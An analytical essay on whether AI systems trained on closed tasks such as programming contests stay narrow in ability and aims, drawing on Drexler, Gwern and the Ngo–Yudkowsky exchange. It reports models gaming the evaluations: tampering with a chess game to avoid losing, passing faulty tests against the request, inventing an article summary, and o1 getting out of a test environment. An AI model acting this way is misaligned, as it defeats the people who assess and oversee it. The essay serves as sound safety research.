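A system that wins contests but struggles elsewhere might seem to have an ability confined to its task. Before any AI system had won a programming contest, AI safety researchers were already arguing about whether such confinement can last. Some think developers can build very strong problem-solvers for bounded tasks without giving them much ability outside those tasks. Others expect strong problem-solving to bring general outcome-steering, or choosing actions by their predicted effects on the world. The researchers mostly discuss theorem-proving and board games, but contest programming is closed in much the same way.

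### Drexler's race car and bus

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a closed task can confine the capability that solves it. He pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, each with a bounded job. He thinks optimising a system harder can make it less capable in general, although people often assume the opposite. A race car, for example, is built for speed and can't carry a load of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route, because that ability would use computing resources without improving the translations.

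This argument holds only if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalises the use of resources and unwanted side effects. Contests only partly meet these conditions. The judge may give a program two seconds to run, but that limit doesn't apply to the model that wrote it. NVIDIA's model would have lost no points at the 2026 IOI if it could also translate poetry. Contest scoring therefore puts little pressure on developers to remove unrelated abilities.

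Drexler also distinguishes human-like skills from human-like goals. A system could learn skills through open-ended exploration and then apply them to bounded tasks, without acquiring anything like a person's life goals. It could also know a great deal about the world, which can help with a bounded task such as translation. But he considers flexible action in the physical world or among people riskier than expertise in theorem-proving.

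### Gwern on tools and agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern expects more autonomous systems to outcompete bounded ones. A tool AI gives a person information to act on, as a map program does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI takes the action itself. Gwern bases this prediction on economics and on how well agents learn.

The economic argument is that people slow a process down. If human work takes up a share h of the total time, AI can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. When h is one half, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Players later chose mainly among the programs' suggestions, and eventually did little more than prepare openings. The decline in human review at the company that doubled its pull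 requests suggests that software companies face similar pressure.

The other argument is that a system learns better when it can choose what to examine, how long to compute and which data to collect. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which brought it to professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when not to act.

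However, much of this agency can stay inside a closed task. AlphaGo's only actions were moves on a Go board, yet it surpassed every human player. OpenAI's o3 also takes an action in Gwern's sense when it writes a slow program to check a fast one. The argument about learning is a good reason to expect strong contest systems to choose their own steps, but only the economic argument, that customers want finished work and not just advice, is a reason to expect those steps to reach beyond the contest.

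### Ngo and Yudkowsky on theorem-proving

Theorem proving is a closer parallel to contests, and the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed it in a written exchange in September 2021. Ngo imagined an AI that learns to prove theorems, perhaps by training against another system that sets the problems. He thought it could become far better than any human mathematician without having goals about the outside world. He saw the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could reason a little but did little to pursue goals. He also thought mathematics relied more on pattern recognition than running a company did, because a chief executive needs motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods.

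Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily they can be separated. Nobody could build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. He suspected that mathematics and practical problem-solving also share a lot, since people prove theorems with brains that evolved for tasks like chipping hand axes and dealing with other people. He argued that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that training may well find a few general patterns that work for all of them before it finds a separate solution for each.

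Ngo objected that ignorance can also mislead people into lumping separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any being that can see can also hear. The disagreement remains partly empirical because neither of them could list the patterns a theorem-prover would learn.

Yudkowsky also conceded that a "shallow" system, which memorised a huge number of proof patterns and relied on extensive search, might prove a famous conjecture without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He and Ngo roughly agreed that such a system would fail on examples slightly outside its training data.

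By that standard, it is hard to call the best contest systems shallow within their own field. They solve new problems every year, including some very hard ones in the 2026 AtCoder final. But it isn't clear how far outside contest programming repository tasks lie, so failures on them don't settle how deep the contest skill is.

Ngo then proposed a planner that writes plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that somebody could describe the real world to the planner as another hypothetical, without changing anything inside the planner. A contest solver can be used the same way. If a company writes up its actual delivery routes as a heuristic contest problem and follows the answer, the solver's output determines where real lorries go, even though the solver works just as it does in a contest.

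### Three claims about a contest winner

People use contest results to support three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. The task is closed.
2. The system that solves it is narrow, meaning that it can do little else.
3. The system's aims stay inside the task.

A system has an aim, in the sense meant here, if its choices reliably lead to the same outcome in different circumstances. It doesn't need to have feelings or wishes. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who finds food in one environment and then in a very different one. Something in the person must be selecting actions that lead to food.

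A system that can solve a closed task may also be able to do things the task doesn't require. GPT-5, for example, is a general-purpose model, and it solved most of the problems at the 2025 ICPC finals.

A narrow system may not keep to the task its designers had in mind. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites earlier work showing that agents trained by reinforcement learning commonly exploit flaws in their scoring. An agent that can play only one video game may still learn to collect points in a way that defeats the purpose of the game. Conversely, a system that keeps to one task may have broad knowledge. Drexler's ideal translator, for example, knows a lot about the world but only translates.

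### Did the winners have to be general?

Chess best supports the claim that a closed task produces a narrow system, since the strongest chess engines can only play chess. AlphaCode was also built only for programming contests. The later winners were either general-purpose models or specialised systems fine-tuned from general ones. This could mean that contests at the highest level require broad ability, or only that starting from a general model cost the least.

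There is a good case that contest solvers are built from general models for practical reasons. Ficek and colleagues gathered 22,000 problems from online platforms and two decades of competitions, while AlphaZero trained on 2,000 times as many games of chess. A model trained only on the contest collection would have to learn English, C++ and algorithms from very little material. General training on text and code supplies most of what is missing, and AI companies had already paid for that training to sell general-purpose models.

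NVIDIA's results show how useful that start is. The table gives the share of available points each model earned on the 2025 IOI problems with a single attempt.

| Model | Parameters | Before contest training | After contest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 30 billion | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Ultra | 550 billion | 45.5% | 50.7% |

After extensive contest training, the small model overtook a model 18 times its size that had not yet received such training. The large model regained the lead after much lighter training. The small model's progress also depended on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger and more general model that Ficek and colleagues used to produce its worked solutions. When they used only reinforcement learning, without these solutions, the small model's score rose to just 24.9% after 30 training steps.

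None of this proves that a contest winner must be general. A developer could train a new model from scratch on millions of contest solutions written by a general one, then check whether it wins contests and fails at everything else. Drexler had already suggested that extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it from experience. If the experiment worked, the winning system would be narrow, although building it would have required a general one. If it failed, the reason might be that contests need broad ability or that the training data were inadequate.

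A narrow system as strong as today's winners would be the contest equivalent of Yudkowsky's shallow prover. It would show that a machine can outperform every human contestant without the additional abilities that engineering requires, so contest results alone would be very weak evidence about engineering. Today's winners are broader, but they got most of their breadth from training on other things, so it doesn't show that contests made them general.

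### Models that act on the game or the scorer

The claim about aims is harder to test, because seeing a system solve a problem in the expected way gives little evidence of what it would do if another way were available. Cases in which the expected way fails are the most informative.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes one such case, a 2025 study in which the AI safety organisation Palisade Research put language models in a losing chess position against the engine Stockfish. In a substantial fraction of trials, reasoning models such as o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek R1 interfered with the game itself instead of losing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which aren't reasoning models, tried this only after a hint that normal play wouldn't succeed.

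A chess engine in that position would have lost, because its moves can affect only the board. The language models had options outside the game and used them to steer the outcome, but they were still trying to win the game they had been given. The study is therefore evidence that a model can use methods from outside a closed task, but much weaker evidence that it can pursue aims outside that task.

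Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models contest-type programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so a program could pass every test only by departing from the problem statement. The models had three attempts and could withdraw without submitting. In other settings, models recorded sales, sorted email or completed office tasks. Every model exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most of the eight settings, and the rates on the easier programming problems were among the highest. In one office task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of a missing article.

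Training on closed tasks seems to make this behaviour more common. The team compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning on automatically checked problems, including mathematics and programming. The rate of exploitation rose by 32% to 170%, so a rate of 10% would become about 13% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

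Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to exploit it. The increase is still a warning about transfer, because a model rewarded for passing tests may carry over a tendency to satisfy the tests at the expense of the request, along with useful habits such as checking its work. Repository benchmarks have the same problem, as the attempts to cheat SWE-Marathon's tests show.

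*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents such behaviour as a sign of what is coming. It describes how OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and argues that AI systems tend to become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. A more modest explanation is that these models have learned to treat passing the check as the whole job. Both explanations predict the same behaviour whenever there is a check to pass, so we can't tell from these cases which is right. Their predictions would differ for a model with wide access and no score to gain.

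### How much depends on tools and access

A common reply is that researchers create these cases through the tools and permissions they give a model. There is much truth in this, since a model that can only return a program cannot alter the judge. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system had no internet access at the 2026 AtCoder finals, and Willison reports the same restriction for the 2025 ICPC finals. With so little access, a system would probably have stayed inside the contest whatever its aims, so a clean contest win is poor evidence that a system's aims are confined.

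Instructions also matter. In one of their settings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tell the model that a particular wrong answer will earn the most points, which it could reasonably take as a request for that answer. In the programming problems, the model's task is to pass the tests, so it is literally following the prompt when it passes the faulty one. The team describes the chess study as a single toy setting, and some of its own settings are deliberately simple too.

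The reply doesn't account for everything. Exploitation fell substantially when the models could withdraw or were explicitly told not to exploit the scoring, but it didn't stop. Denying access isn't always possible either, because an agent that repairs software needs to edit files and run code, and may need to read documentation online. Gwern's economic argument implies that customers will keep asking for agents with more access.

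Drexler would answer that developers can control what information and resources cross a system's boundaries, even if they don't understand how it works inside. Cursor reportedly did this when it blocked access to published fixes on SWE-bench Pro, which removed a shortcut and left most of Claude Opus 4.8's useful ability in place. But the harness, not the task, confined the model, since the task and the model were the same before and after the change.

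### What weak or strong transfer would imply

The few training experiments so far have found little or no transfer from contests to repository work, with wide uncertainty. If transfer remained weak in much larger models, that would support Drexler and Ngo. A model could then be very good at a closed task but only modestly good at related ones, and developers would have some choice about which abilities to build.

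Weak transfer would be less of a problem for Yudkowsky's broader view. He had already said that theorem-proving might generalise relatively slowly, especially in a system that combined shallow pattern recognition with a separate search. Gwern's argument would hardly be affected, because if contest practice doesn't produce a good engineering agent, developers can train on engineering tasks directly, as Surge AI did.

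Strong transfer would support Yudkowsky's idea of shared patterns, and developers could no longer count on limiting a model's abilities by limiting its training tasks. Drexler could still defend bounded services, because his proposal limits the job a system does but allows it broad knowledge. Strong transfer would be harder to reconcile with Ngo's expectation that systems would lack abilities their training never rewarded.

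Ngo's own example was an agent trained on scientific experiments lasting hours or days. He suggested it would be very good at them, but over a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because nobody had trained its long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that one language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens had gone on to handle about 4,000. Ngo said a tenfold extension didn't surprise him. Surge AI's experiment partly supports both views. After training on shorter jobs, its model completed more of the very long SWE-Marathon jobs than before, but still failed most of them.

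Transfer of either kind would show which tasks a system can do, but not whether it has aims of its own. Skill and conduct can vary somewhat independently. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the highest rates of exploitation in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although all three were leading models at release. Researchers could test how contest training affects conduct by giving versions of one model from before and after that training the same repository tools and a faulty test suite, then counting how often each version satisfies the tests instead of the request.
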